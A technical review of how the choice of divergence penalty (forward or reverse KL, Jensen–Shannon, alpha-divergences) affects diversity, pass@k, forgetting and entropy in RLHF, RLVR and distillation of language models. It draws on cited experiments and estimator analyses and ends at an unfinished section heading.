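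Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, note that chi-squared meets the condition once t log t is added to (t − 1)². This mixed penalty is one proposed defence against overoptimization. They also analyze RLHF that collects new preferences as it trains. For every f that meets the condition, their algorithm's total shortfall from the optimum grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. But the guarantee includes a constant that depends on f. Working it out gives 1 for reverse KL, but for forward KL it is the largest ratio π/π_ref that any optimal policy reaches, which can be very large when good answers are rare. The bound is then too loose to be useful, although the algorithm might still perform well.

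Wang and colleagues tested f-DPO with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. The accuracy column apparently gives the share of preference pairs that the model ranks correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
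| α-divergences | 57.4–61.7% | 12.85–12.98 | 0.839–0.849 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

Wang and colleagues present this as a trade-off between alignment and diversity that developers can adjust by choosing the divergence. The forward-KL model, at 54.3%, may simply have learned less from the preferences, since a model that learns little from them also stays close to its starting point and keeps most of its variety. Comparing it with a reverse-KL model at a larger β would have shown whether forward KL improves the trade-off or just has the same effect as raising β.

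The f-DPO paper also tests PPO with each penalty by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews. Adding a forward-KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty to the reward made training unstable, because these penalties vary over a much wider range than the usual log-ratio. Moving the penalty into a separate loss term helped. f-DPO reached higher rewards than either version of PPO at the same divergence from the reference model. The models are small and old now, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

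### Forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties in RLVR

After RLVR, models often give a correct answer more reliably on one attempt but gain less from further attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou et al., 2025) attributes the smaller gains to using a reverse-KL penalty or no penalty, and proposes forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence instead.

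Li and colleagues change more than the divergence. Before training, they sample eight responses to each prompt from the reference model and set aside the prompts it nearly always solves (the threshold is six correct responses for Llama and seven for Qwen). They run RL with no penalty on the remaining prompts. On the set-aside prompts, they drop the reward and train only on the divergence, using stored correct responses from the reference model. With forward KL, this second part is filtered SFT on the model's earlier answers. They compare it to rehearsal and experience replay.

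The Jensen–Shannon loss pulls a stored response back to its original probability and then stops, because the slope of the Jensen–Shannon generator is zero when π = π_ref. Forward KL instead keeps raising the response's probability for as long as training continues.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on the Bird benchmark, then tested it on Bird, on a second query benchmark called Spider, and on six mathematics benchmarks unrelated to the training. Single-answer scores use greedy decoding, and the mathematics score averages pass@8, pass@16 and pass@64.

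| | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

On the benchmark used for training, forward and reverse KL perform almost equally well, and neither restores the original pass@16. On the other tasks, the forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon versions retain much more of the model's earlier abilities than the reverse-KL version does.

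When the training data was mathematics instead, the same Llama model's average pass@k fell from 55.1 before RL to 51.8 with GRPO, 49.6 with reverse KL and 54.4 with forward KL. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved under every method, from 65.4 to 68.0 with reverse KL, 70.4 with forward KL and 70.7 with Jensen–Shannon.

These comparisons cannot separate the effect of the KL's direction from the effect of rehearsal. Li and colleagues describe splitting prompts into mastered and unmastered as part of their own method, not of the reverse-KL baseline. The forward-KL version also trains on correct responses from the reference model, while a reverse-KL penalty is applied to the current model's own responses. A cleaner test would apply reverse KL to the same mastered prompts.

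Their runs with α-divergences come closest to that test. As the divergence moved from reverse KL toward forward KL, pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1 to 82.5 to 83.6, compared with 85.7 for forward KL. This suggests the direction has some effect. On mathematics, however, the α-divergence nearest to reverse KL already scored 57.9, compared with 48.5 for the reverse-KL baseline, so much of that gap may come from the rest of the method.

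The amount of rehearsal matters even when the divergence stays the same. With Jensen–Shannon and a threshold of eight correct responses out of eight, the divergence term applied to only 692 of 8,958 prompts, and pass@16 on Bird was 73.5. When the reward and the Jensen–Shannon term both applied to every prompt, pass@16 rose to 76.6, above the original model, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4, below GRPO with no penalty.

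### Comparisons from 2026

Later experiments give conflicting results about which direction works better. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared forward and reverse KL penalties on mathematics with Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that reverse KL performed better. The paper attributes this to forward KL keeping entropy higher than was useful for the task.

*EMA Policy Gradient* found the opposite with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that answers questions with a search engine. Forward KL averaged 42.3% across seven datasets, and reverse KL 36.4%. Both runs used a moving average of the policy as the reference, and the penalty compared the most probable next tokens directly instead of relying only on the sampled one. Forward KL kept the policy's entropy higher for most of training, which seems to have helped. Adding a term that moves probability away from the most likely tokens raised reverse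 KL to 42.5% and barely changed forward KL. The forward-KL run also used half the learning rate, which complicates the comparison, but its advantage still looks like an effect of higher entropy, which a developer could obtain in other ways.

In image generation, the choice of divergence made little difference. Chiang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training*, trained two models that produce images token by token, changing only the penalty. For the stronger model, Janus-7B, scores from the reward model used in training ranged only from 0.2737 to 0.2748 across the penalties on one benchmark. Jensen–Shannon was slightly ahead on most measures of quality. The diversity results were mixed. For the other model, LlamaGen, forward KL produced images with the lowest pixel entropy on all three benchmarks, although a "mode-covering"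 divergence might be expected to produce more varied images.

Chiang and colleagues credit Jensen–Shannon's results partly to its zero slope at the reference model, where reverse and forward KL have slopes of 1 and −1. They argue that these nonzero slopes act as offsets that bias training. But adding the same constant to every token's reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, so the offsets can add noise to the gradient but cannot by themselves bias it.

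### When the penalty applied is not the one named

All these comparisons assume that the training code applies the intended penalty. GRPO's K3 loss does not, since it acts on each token like a forward KL. The gradient of a KL divergence has two parts, because changing the model changes both the log-ratio of each sample and how often each sample appears. Differentiating an estimate of the KL made from samples captures only the change in the log-ratio, which causes the mismatch. Tang and Munos (2025) derive the consequences for the common estimators in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, and *EMA Policy Gradient* adds a corrected estimator, K4. In the table, w is π_ref/π for a sampled token, and each estimator is part of the loss.

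| Estimator | Formula | Average value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −log w | Reverse KL | Zero |
| K2 | ½(log w)² | Not a KL | Reverse KL |
| K3 | w − 1 − log w | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
| K4 | −log w, held fixed, times π/(π held fixed) | Reverse KL | Reverse KL |

K3's gradient also changes the optimum. Tang and Munos show that in a problem with a single decision, training with K3 converges to βπ_ref/(λ − r), the forward-KL solution. In the three-response example, this would produce (0.24, 0.57, 0.19) instead of the expected (0.17, 0.62, 0.21). In Tang and Munos's simulations, the policy trained with the correct gradient got closer to the tilted policy as the number of samples grew, while the policy trained with K3 leveled off at a fixed distance from it.

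The expected gradient of K3 comes entirely from the term w − 1, which is there only to reduce noise. This term averages to zero, so multiplying it by any constant c leaves the KL estimate correct on average. But the expected gradient becomes c times that of forward KL, so setting c = 0 removes the penalty. K4 multiplies the log-ratio by a factor that always equals 1 but has the gradient of log π, which restores the part of the gradient that K3 leaves out.

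In the gradient of the KL between distributions over whole responses, each token's term includes the log-ratios of all later tokens, because an early token affects the text that follows. Most GRPO-style code penalizes each token only for its own log-ratio. Tang and Munos show that K3 applied this way does not follow the gradient of any KL between whole responses, because the contexts come from the current model while the next-token comparison is a forward KL.

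Researchers disagree about whether to fix this. The results of Shah and colleagues favor the correct whole-response gradient, but *EMA Policy Gradient* recommends the per-token penalty for long reasoning. It does so partly because WARP, an earlier method with a whole-response penalty, scored 10.6% on the search task, compared with 31.2% for plain GRPO. This is weak evidence against the whole-response penalty, because WARP also differs from GRPO in other ways.

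Samples from an older policy add another error unless importance weights correct for it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that GRPO weights its KL term incorrectly, and derives the correct weights for both KL directions. The paper's method, regularized policy gradient, scored up to 6 percentage points higher on competition mathematics than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. The method also changes the clipping and updates the reference model during training, so the corrected KL term may account for only part of the gain.

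These errors affect how to read the comparisons above. If the reverse-KL baseline of Li and colleagues used GRPO's standard K3 loss, its gradient at each token was already that of a forward KL. The two methods would then have differed mainly in whether the penalty was applied to the current model's responses or the reference model's.

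## Does reverse KL explain the loss of diversity after RL?

There are three common explanations for why models give less varied responses after RL. The first is that RL minimizes reverse KL, a mode-seeking divergence, so the model keeps only some of the target's good answers. The second is that the target itself is narrow, and the third is that the model cannot represent the target and learns a narrow approximation. Each explanation has some support, but in several experiments models became less diverse than the optimum of their objective, which suggests that the course of training matters too.

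### The evidence that RL reduces diversity

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares the stages of RLHF and finds that RLHF generalizes better than SFT to inputs unlike the training data, but produces less diverse outputs. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the variety of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its whole outputs and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

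For RLVR, the best-known evidence comes from pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

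Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model and the RL-trained model each solved 25 of these. The base model gave sound reasoning at least once for 24 of them, and the RL-trained model did so for 23. Low entropy explains only part of the result. When the RL-trained model's sampling temperature was raised until its entropy matched that of the base model, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

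Kruszewski and colleagues later found the same crossover on Lean proofs, where the base model overtook a GRPO-trained one by k = 16. Li and colleagues also write that pass@k often falls in RLVR, even when pass@1 improves. Yue and colleagues left open whether larger RL runs would eventually surpass the base model.

### What a fall in pass@k means

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

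pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This formula does not depend on how varied the model's correct answers are. A model that always writes the same correct proof for a problem has a pass@k of 100% on that problem. When average pass@k falls at large k, the model has become much less likely to solve some problems. Yue and colleagues found that after RL, the model's accuracy was near 100% on more problems, but it was also zero on more problems.

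Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@256 is 99.4%. If RL raises one success rate to 90% and lowers the other to zero, average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls to 50%.

The tilted policy has higher odds of passing than the reference model on every prompt, so its pass@k is higher at every k. A narrow target therefore cannot explain a drop in pass@k on the training problems. Either training stopped before reaching the tilted policy, or the model could not represent it. On new problems, pass@k could also fall because the model generalizes poorly.

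### Changing the divergence on Lean proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the loss of diversity comes from the divergence, not the target. To test this, they kept the filtered model as the target and varied α, which moves the divergence from forward KL at 0 toward reverse KL at 1. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs, for 200 steps on about 10,000 solvable problems, and sampled 256 proofs for each of 200 held-out problems.

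The last column of the table measures the variety of premises, meaning the lemmas and earlier theorems that the proofs use.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@256 | Premise entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α = 0.5 | 62.8% | 86.5% | 3.86 |
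| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α = 0.96 | 69.6% | 86.0% | 3.16 |
| α = 0.97 | 70.3% | 81.5% | 2.85 |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

Low values of α preserved coverage, and high values gave results much like GRPO's. At α = 0.96, the model nearly matched GRPO on one attempt and solved ten more of the 200 problems than GRPO did in 256 attempts. At α = 0.97 it solved nine fewer than at 0.96, and at 0.98 it solved four more than at 0.97. Differences of a few problems may therefore be noise, including the four-problem lead of α = 0.25 over the original model.

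Kruszewski and colleagues also sorted the problems by how often each model solved them. Training with GRPO or with α = 0.999 made many medium and hard problems easy, but left others unsolved in all 256 attempts. With α = 0.25, fewer problems became easier and only three became unsolved. GRPO with β = 0.1 showed the same pattern.

The run with β = 0.1 weakens the case against reverse KL. It used the usual kind of KL penalty and came within 1.3 points of the α = 0.25 run on pass@1 and within three problems of it on pass@256. If the code used GRPO's standard K3 loss, though, the penalty acted like a forward KL on each token, which complicates the comparison. The GRPO run that lost coverage had no KL penalty, so the identity that links RL to reverse KL does not apply to it. Yue and colleagues also left out the penalty when they compared six RL algorithms, which all ended with similar results.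 When they added one with β = 0.001, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 dropped sharply. A penalty that weak barely changes the optimum for a yes-or-no reward, so the optimum does not explain the drop.

None of the trained models came near its target. The filtered model always passes, but the model trained with α = 0.25 passed 62% of the time. If the penalty in the β = 0.1 run applied to whole responses, its tilted policy would pass at least 95% of the time on any problem that the original model solves once in a thousand attempts. The trained model passed 60.7% of the time. Some of this gap may come from testing on new problems. Still, the experiment is probably better evidence of how each divergence moves a model during 200 steps than of where it would eventually take the model.

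Kruszewski and colleagues recognize both possibilities and suggest separating them by starting with a low α and raising it during training. If the final model is more diverse than one trained with a high α throughout, the training path matters. If it is equally narrow, the cause is more likely the optimum that a limited model reaches under that divergence. They leave this experiment for future work and acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one base model.

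### Hard problems and the divergence

The divergence could also affect pass@k through the importance it gives to hard problems. At α = 0, the formula that separates failures from distortion among the passing responses becomes

KL(π_f ‖ π) = −log(pass rate) + KL(π_f ‖ π_pass)

where π_pass is again the policy conditioned on passing.

Suppose a change to the model's weights raises the pass rate on one problem from 50% to 90% but lowers it on another from 1% to 0.01%. The average reward over the two problems goes up, because it rises by 0.40 on the first and falls by less than 0.01 on the second. The first part of the forward KL falls by 0.59 nats on the first problem and rises by 4.61 on the second. Training with plain RL would make this change and training with forward KL probably would not, even if each problem had only one correct answer.

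Some of the benefit of low α on pass@256 may therefore come from protecting hard problems rather than from covering several proofs of the same theorem. A trainer could test this by giving hard problems more weight in ordinary RL without changing the divergence within each problem. One baseline in the Lean experiment preserved coverage without a change of divergence. It was GRPO with a bonus for correct proofs to which the model assigns low probability, and it scored 67.7% with one attempt and 86.0% with 256, about the same as α = 0.9.

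*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also attributes the collapse to reverse KL. Its method adds a term to GRPO that compares the model's relative preferences among the responses in each sampled group with shares proportional to the exponential of each response's reward. On hard optimization problems given as text, such as finding short routes, the method reached a solution-quality score of 43.9%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO.

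This result does not isolate the effect of the divergence either, because the new term also changes the target, giving equally good responses equal shares regardless of the reference model. The term also uses a squared difference instead of the forward KL in the theory. The paper derives that, without an entropy bonus, the target of RL shrinks to the response with the highest reward, so a model that fitted that target perfectly would be just as narrow under forward KL.

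### When the target itself is narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a model can lose diversity by solving the RL problem correctly. Tilting multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(difference in reward / β), so a small difference in reward can produce a large difference in probability. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then β = 0.001 makes the higher-scoring one e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³, times as probable. A reward model will rarely give two good essays exactly the same score, so at such a low β the target puts nearly all its probability on the top-scoring response.

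Outcomes with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference model, however small β is. GX-Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 100 possible outcomes.

When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β determines which response is more probable. In one of their examples, a response with reward 0.75 is about 6.7 times as likely under the reference model as a response with reward 1. The two become equally probable at β ≈ 0.132. At β = 0.15, the lower-reward response is still slightly more probable. At β = 0.1, the higher-reward response is 1.8 times as probable as the other, and at β = 0.01 it is about ten billion times as probable. Only a narrow range of β gives both responses substantial probability.

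An entropy bonus helps with one of these problems. If the objective also includes η times the policy's entropy, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp( r(y)/(β+η) )

The exponent on π_ref flattens the reference model's preferences. With η = β, a ratio of 15 to 1 between equally good answers becomes 3.9 to 1. Differences in reward still have an exponential effect, but the larger denominator weakens it.

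A forward-KL penalty does not remove the problem, because the optimal policy still keeps the reference model's ratio between equally good responses. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of the reward objective with this penalty is not generally the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so forward KL's reputation for covering modes does not apply to this objective.

### Changing the target with MARA

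GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward so that the optimum covers all good responses evenly. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), first sets a threshold for a good response. Among the good responses in a batch, it picks the one with the highest probability under the reference model as the anchor, z. It leaves rewards below the threshold alone and replaces the reward of every good response y with

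r(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

Rarer good responses therefore get a larger bonus. When we substitute the new reward into the tilted policy, π_ref(y) cancels, so every good response has the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β).

In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the second response becomes the anchor, and the third gets a bonus of 0.5 × log 3 = 0.55. The optimum changes from (0.17, 0.62, 0.21) to (0.12, 0.44, 0.44).

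This cancellation works only with a reverse-KL penalty. With a forward-KL penalty, the same bonus overcorrects in this example and gives (0.18, 0.24, 0.58), but GX-Chen and colleagues report good results with both penalties.

In their simplest language-model experiment, they asked Qwen2.5-3B to choose 1 or 2 at random and rewarded both answers equally. With ordinary RL, all but one of the plotted runs, which covered a range of β, collapsed onto a single answer. Most of these settled on 1, which the original model favored. With MARA, many runs gave the two answers almost equally often while still learning the required format.

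MARA clearly helped, but the tilted target policy does not fully explain why ordinary RL collapsed. With equal rewards, that policy keeps the original model's ratio of 1s to 2s. It would give only 1s if the original model almost never answered 2, and it would never give mostly 2s. The runs that settled on 2 therefore moved away from the optimum of their objective, and many of the others probably overshot it.

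The results were more mixed on open-ended tasks. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a reward model, then sampled ten answers to each test prompt. One measure was the number of distinct ideas in the ten answers.

| | Test reward | Distinct ideas | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO (a similar RL algorithm) | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
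| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

Ordinary RL did not measurably reduce the number of distinct ideas, given standard errors of about 0.25. MARA with forward KL raised that number, but semantic diversity, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, was lower in every trained version than in the original model.

In a drug-design task, MARA found more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method within a fixed budget (6,834 compared with 6,569), but they were not clearly more varied. A measure of how many structurally different groups the molecules formed was 59 for MARA, with a standard deviation of 8, and 67 for the standard method.

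For long texts, a developer may not want probability spread evenly over all correct responses. There are vastly more clumsy ways to write a correct solution than natural ones, and MARA's exact optimum gives each clumsy version the same probability as the anchor. A model that reached this optimum could produce mostly strange text that passes the check. This probably doesn't happen in practice, because the model samples only a tiny fraction of the possible responses and training stops early.

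*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also proposes a change to the objective. It argues that the pressure to collapse comes from maximizing average reward, while the KL penalty merely opposes that pressure. Its remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing that outcome. If the trainer holds the divided reward fixed during an update, the average gradient is

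Σ π(o) · ( r(o)/π(o) ) ∇log π(o) = Σ r(o) ∇log π(o)

For nonnegative rewards, this is the gradient for using forward KL to fit the policy to a distribution proportional to reward. The remedy therefore changes both the target and the divergence, so even if diversity improves, we can't tell whether the original target or the original divergence had reduced it.

### When the model cannot represent the target

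*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, by Marc Dymetman, a co-author of Kruszewski, attributes the collapse to reverse KL combined with misspecification. A language model can easily give the same correct response every time, because it has to learn only one next token at each step. Matching the filtered model may require it to coordinate its choices over the whole response. If the model can't do that, a small β favors the single response, because a higher pass rate outweighs any distance from the original model.

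Dymetman tested this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, which is true of nine of the 27 possible sequences. About 35% of the base model's samples pass. The trained model is a bigram model, in which the last token can depend on the middle token but not on the first, so it cannot represent the filtered model. With so few sequences, Dymetman could calculate the objective and its gradient exactly.

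| β | Entropy (nats) | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread widely |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

Near the base model the entropy is about 3.1 nats, and the filtered model's is about 2.0. At the smallest β, the trained model's forward KL from the filtered model was about 6.3 nats. Other bigram models fit the filtered model much better. The lowest forward KL among them is about 1.0 nats, and another bigram model has roughly half the trained model's total variation distance to the filtered model. But the model with the lowest forward KL passes only 39% of the time, barely more often than the base model, so it would be a poor choice for a developer who needs correct answers.

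Misspecification forces some loss of variety here. In a bigram model that always passes, the middle token must determine the last one, and the last must equal the first. Such a model can produce at most three different sequences, so its entropy cannot exceed log 3, or 1.10 nats.

Misspecification does not explain the further collapse from three sequences to one. A bigram model can get arbitrarily close to a policy that copies its first token twice and divides its probability among 000, 111 and 222 in the base model's proportions. This policy gets the full reward and is closer to the base model than a policy that produces only 000, so it scores higher on the KL-regularized objective at every β. Gradient ascent got stuck at a worse solution even though the gradient was exact.

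Dymetman reports a similar failure when the last token could depend on both earlier tokens. The model family then contained the filtered model, but training at a small β still collapsed. The strong early push toward correct answers drove the model close to a single response before it could approach the filtered model. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the path of training matters even when the model can represent the target.

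### Why a collapsed model recovers slowly

The gradient of the RL objective shows why the path training takes matters. Suppose training in the three-response example with β = 0.001 has almost eliminated the first response and left the second at 0.999 and the third at 0.001. The optimum gives the third response a probability of 0.25. But the gradient pushing its score up equals its current probability times its advantage (including the KL penalty), which is about 0.000006, compared with 0.06 at the start of training.

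The push toward the neglected response is weak because a small β makes the penalty small and because, as in distillation, the reverse-KL gradient is multiplied by the model's own probability for that response. The push is also noisy when the model generates its own training samples, since it rarely produces the neglected response. The direction of the KL can therefore reduce diversity for a long time even if it has no effect on the final optimum.

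### Where the explanations conflict

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as diversity. For Kruszewski and colleagues, a model preserves diversity if it keeps the original model's proportions among correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues require every high-reward answer to have a high probability. Suppose the original model gives one correct proof 1,000 times as often as another. The filtered model keeps that ratio, so it fully preserves diversity by Kruszewski and colleagues' definition but has collapsed by GX-Chen and colleagues' definition. The right definition depends on what the developer needs, so no experiment can settle the question. For example, one proof is enough to establish a theorem, but a chemist may want many different molecules.

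They also disagree about facts. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence and consider the target sound, while GX-Chen and colleagues describe collapse as the natural result of matching the target correctly. With yes-or-no rewards, the exact optimum keeps the original proportions among correct answers and raises every pass rate, so matching it cannot explain a fall in pass@k on the training problems or the runs that settled on the number 2. With graded rewards and a small β, the optimum is narrow, and changing the divergence would not help a model that can reach it. The target therefore explains the loss better in RLHF, where reward models give graded scores, than in RLVR.

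Dymetman agrees with Kruszewski and colleagues that the filtered model is a good target and that other divergences may approximate it better. But the unrestricted model collapses, so misspecification is not necessary for collapse, and the better bigram policy shows that the reverse-KL optimum can be more varied than the policy training finds.

A trainer could separate the explanations with a task that has only a few correct answers, such as choosing between 1 and 2. The trainer would measure the original model's probabilities for the answers, calculate the tilted policy, and fine-tune one copy of the model on samples from it. If no amount of such training makes the copy match the tilted policy, the model is probably misspecified for that target. If the copy does match, the trainer would run RL with the same β on both the copy and the original model:

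- If both end at the tilted policy, any remaining lack of variety comes from the target.
- If the copy stays there and the original model ends up narrower, the path of training is responsible.
- If the copy also becomes narrower, the algorithm is not following the stated objective reliably, perhaps because of clipping, sampling noise or a faulty KL estimate.

Repeating the runs with forward KL to the same tilted policy would then show whether the direction of the KL changes the final result or only how quickly the model reaches it.

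## Which matters more, the divergence or the source of the samples?

Which matters more depends on the outcome being measured. In distillation experiments, the divergence changes a model's entropy more than the source of the samples does. For forgetting, most of the evidence suggests that the source matters more, because models usually keep more of their earlier abilities when they train on their own recent outputs. Comparing SFT with RL can't on its own show which matters more, because it changes both the divergence and the source.

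### Separating the two at each token

When a KL compares whole responses, its direction determines where the samples come from, unless the trainer reweights them as f-DPG does.

Because log-probabilities add up over tokens, such a KL splits into next-token KLs:

KL(a ‖ b) = Σₜ average of KL( a(yₜ | prefix) ‖ b(yₜ | prefix) )

A prefix is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the average is over prefixes drawn from the first distribution, a. KL between whole responses is therefore the sum of the expected KLs at each token, in the same direction, with prefixes drawn from the target for forward KL and from the model for reverse KL.

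A trainer who writes the loss token by token can choose the two separately. In distillation, the teacher can supply its full next-token distribution after any prefix, including one that the student wrote. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, match the four combinations to familiar methods:

| Prefixes from | Forward KL at each token | Reverse KL at each token |
|---|---|---|
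| Teacher | SFT on the teacher's outputs | Similar to offline RL |
| Student | Similar to DAgger | On-policy distillation |

Suppose each response has two tokens, A or B. The teacher starts with A 90% of the time and the student 50%. After A they agree. After B the teacher gives A and B 0.5 each, while the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The four losses, in nats, are:

| Prefixes from | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
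|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Student | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Only 0.42 and 0.69 are KL divergences between whole responses. The student's error after B gets five times as much weight when the prefixes come from the student, because the student starts with B five times as often as the teacher.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student generates a response, and the reward for each token is the teacher's log-probability for that token minus the student's. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang et al., 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models trained with this method or a similar one.

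Like most GRPO penalties, the usual version credits each token only with its own log-ratio, so its gradient is a biased estimate of the gradient of the whole-response reverse KL. Fu and colleagues show that the biased gradient is more stable. Their upper bound on its variance grows with the square of the response length, compared with the fourth power for the full gradient.

The student also isn't rewarded for avoiding text on which the teacher is unreliable. In one of their examples, the student fell into a repetition loop, and the teacher, given the repeated text, also assigned high probability to more repetition, so the rewards barely discouraged the loop. Comparing the two models on the teacher's most probable tokens, instead of only on the sampled one, raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average on five mathematics benchmarks from 36.4% to 41.7%. Much of that gain may come from avoiding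 a tokenization problem, since masking mismatched special tokens raised the original method's average to 40.7%.

### Entropy in distillation

Zucchet and Linderman tested all four combinations of divergence (forward or reverse KL) and text source (student or teacher). They trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base as the student with Qwen3 teachers of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for a total of twelve runs of 800 steps each on mathematics problems. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both text sources. Training on the student's own text gave higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. The low entropy of on-policy distillation therefore comes from reverse KL, and on-policy sampling slightly counteracts it.

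A student's average entropy can change simply because it writes different text. But forward KL still raised entropy and reverse KL still lowered it when entropy was measured on a fixed set of teacher responses. Each run used a single random seed, but the pattern held for all three teachers, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The effect on accuracy was less clear. When sampled at temperature 1, the students trained with forward KL were less accurate than before training. At temperature 0.6, all twelve students scored between 43.0% and 46.3% on the MATH500 benchmark, compared with 42.9% before training. A model with higher entropy is more likely to pick a wrong token somewhere in a long solution, and a lower temperature reduces that risk.

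Zhao and colleagues had earlier run the same four combinations with the same student, and also varied the length of the training text. These are their MATH500 results with the 4-billion-parameter teacher, with accuracy averaged over three attempts and length in tokens.

| Prefixes | KL | Accuracy, 128-token training | Length | Accuracy, 4,096-token training | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Forward | 37.7% | 2,727 | 42.1% | 6,257 |
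| Teacher | Reverse | 41.3% | 2,140 | 43.5% | 7,951 |
| Student | Forward | 34.3% | 3,876 | 46.4% | 2,031 |
| Student | Reverse | 42.7% | 2,482 | 47.4% | 8,189 |

Across both teachers and four benchmarks, reverse KL added 2.45 points of accuracy and student prefixes added 1.80. Which added more depended on length. With 128 tokens, reverse KL added 3.68 points and the source of the prefixes made almost no difference. With 4,096 tokens, reverse KL added 1.21 points and student prefixes added 3.55, probably because longer student text can drift further from the teacher's. Reverse KL did not improve pass@k, and slightly lowered it in the long runs.

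At both lengths, the direction of the KL affected entropy more than the source of the samples did, and in the long runs reverse KL drove entropy close to zero. Almost every response from the students trained with reverse KL in the long runs reached the limit of 8,192 tokens, yet nearly half were correct, so these students were probably giving an answer and then failing to stop. If they were repeating themselves, that would explain part of the low entropy.

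The collapse is avoidable without changing the divergence or the source of the samples. Zhao and colleagues started on-policy reverse-KL training with short responses and lengthened them only while entropy stayed above a threshold. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 47.4% to 61.4%, and the average response shrank to 1,049 tokens.

Low entropy can also hurt later training. After long distillation on student prefixes, the reverse-KL student began GRPO at about 45% on MATH500 and fell to about 36%. The forward-KL student began at about 40% and rose to about 45%. A developer who plans to run RL after distillation may therefore prefer the forward-KL student, even though it scores lower at first.

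### Does this contradict the claim that mode-seeking doesn't appear?

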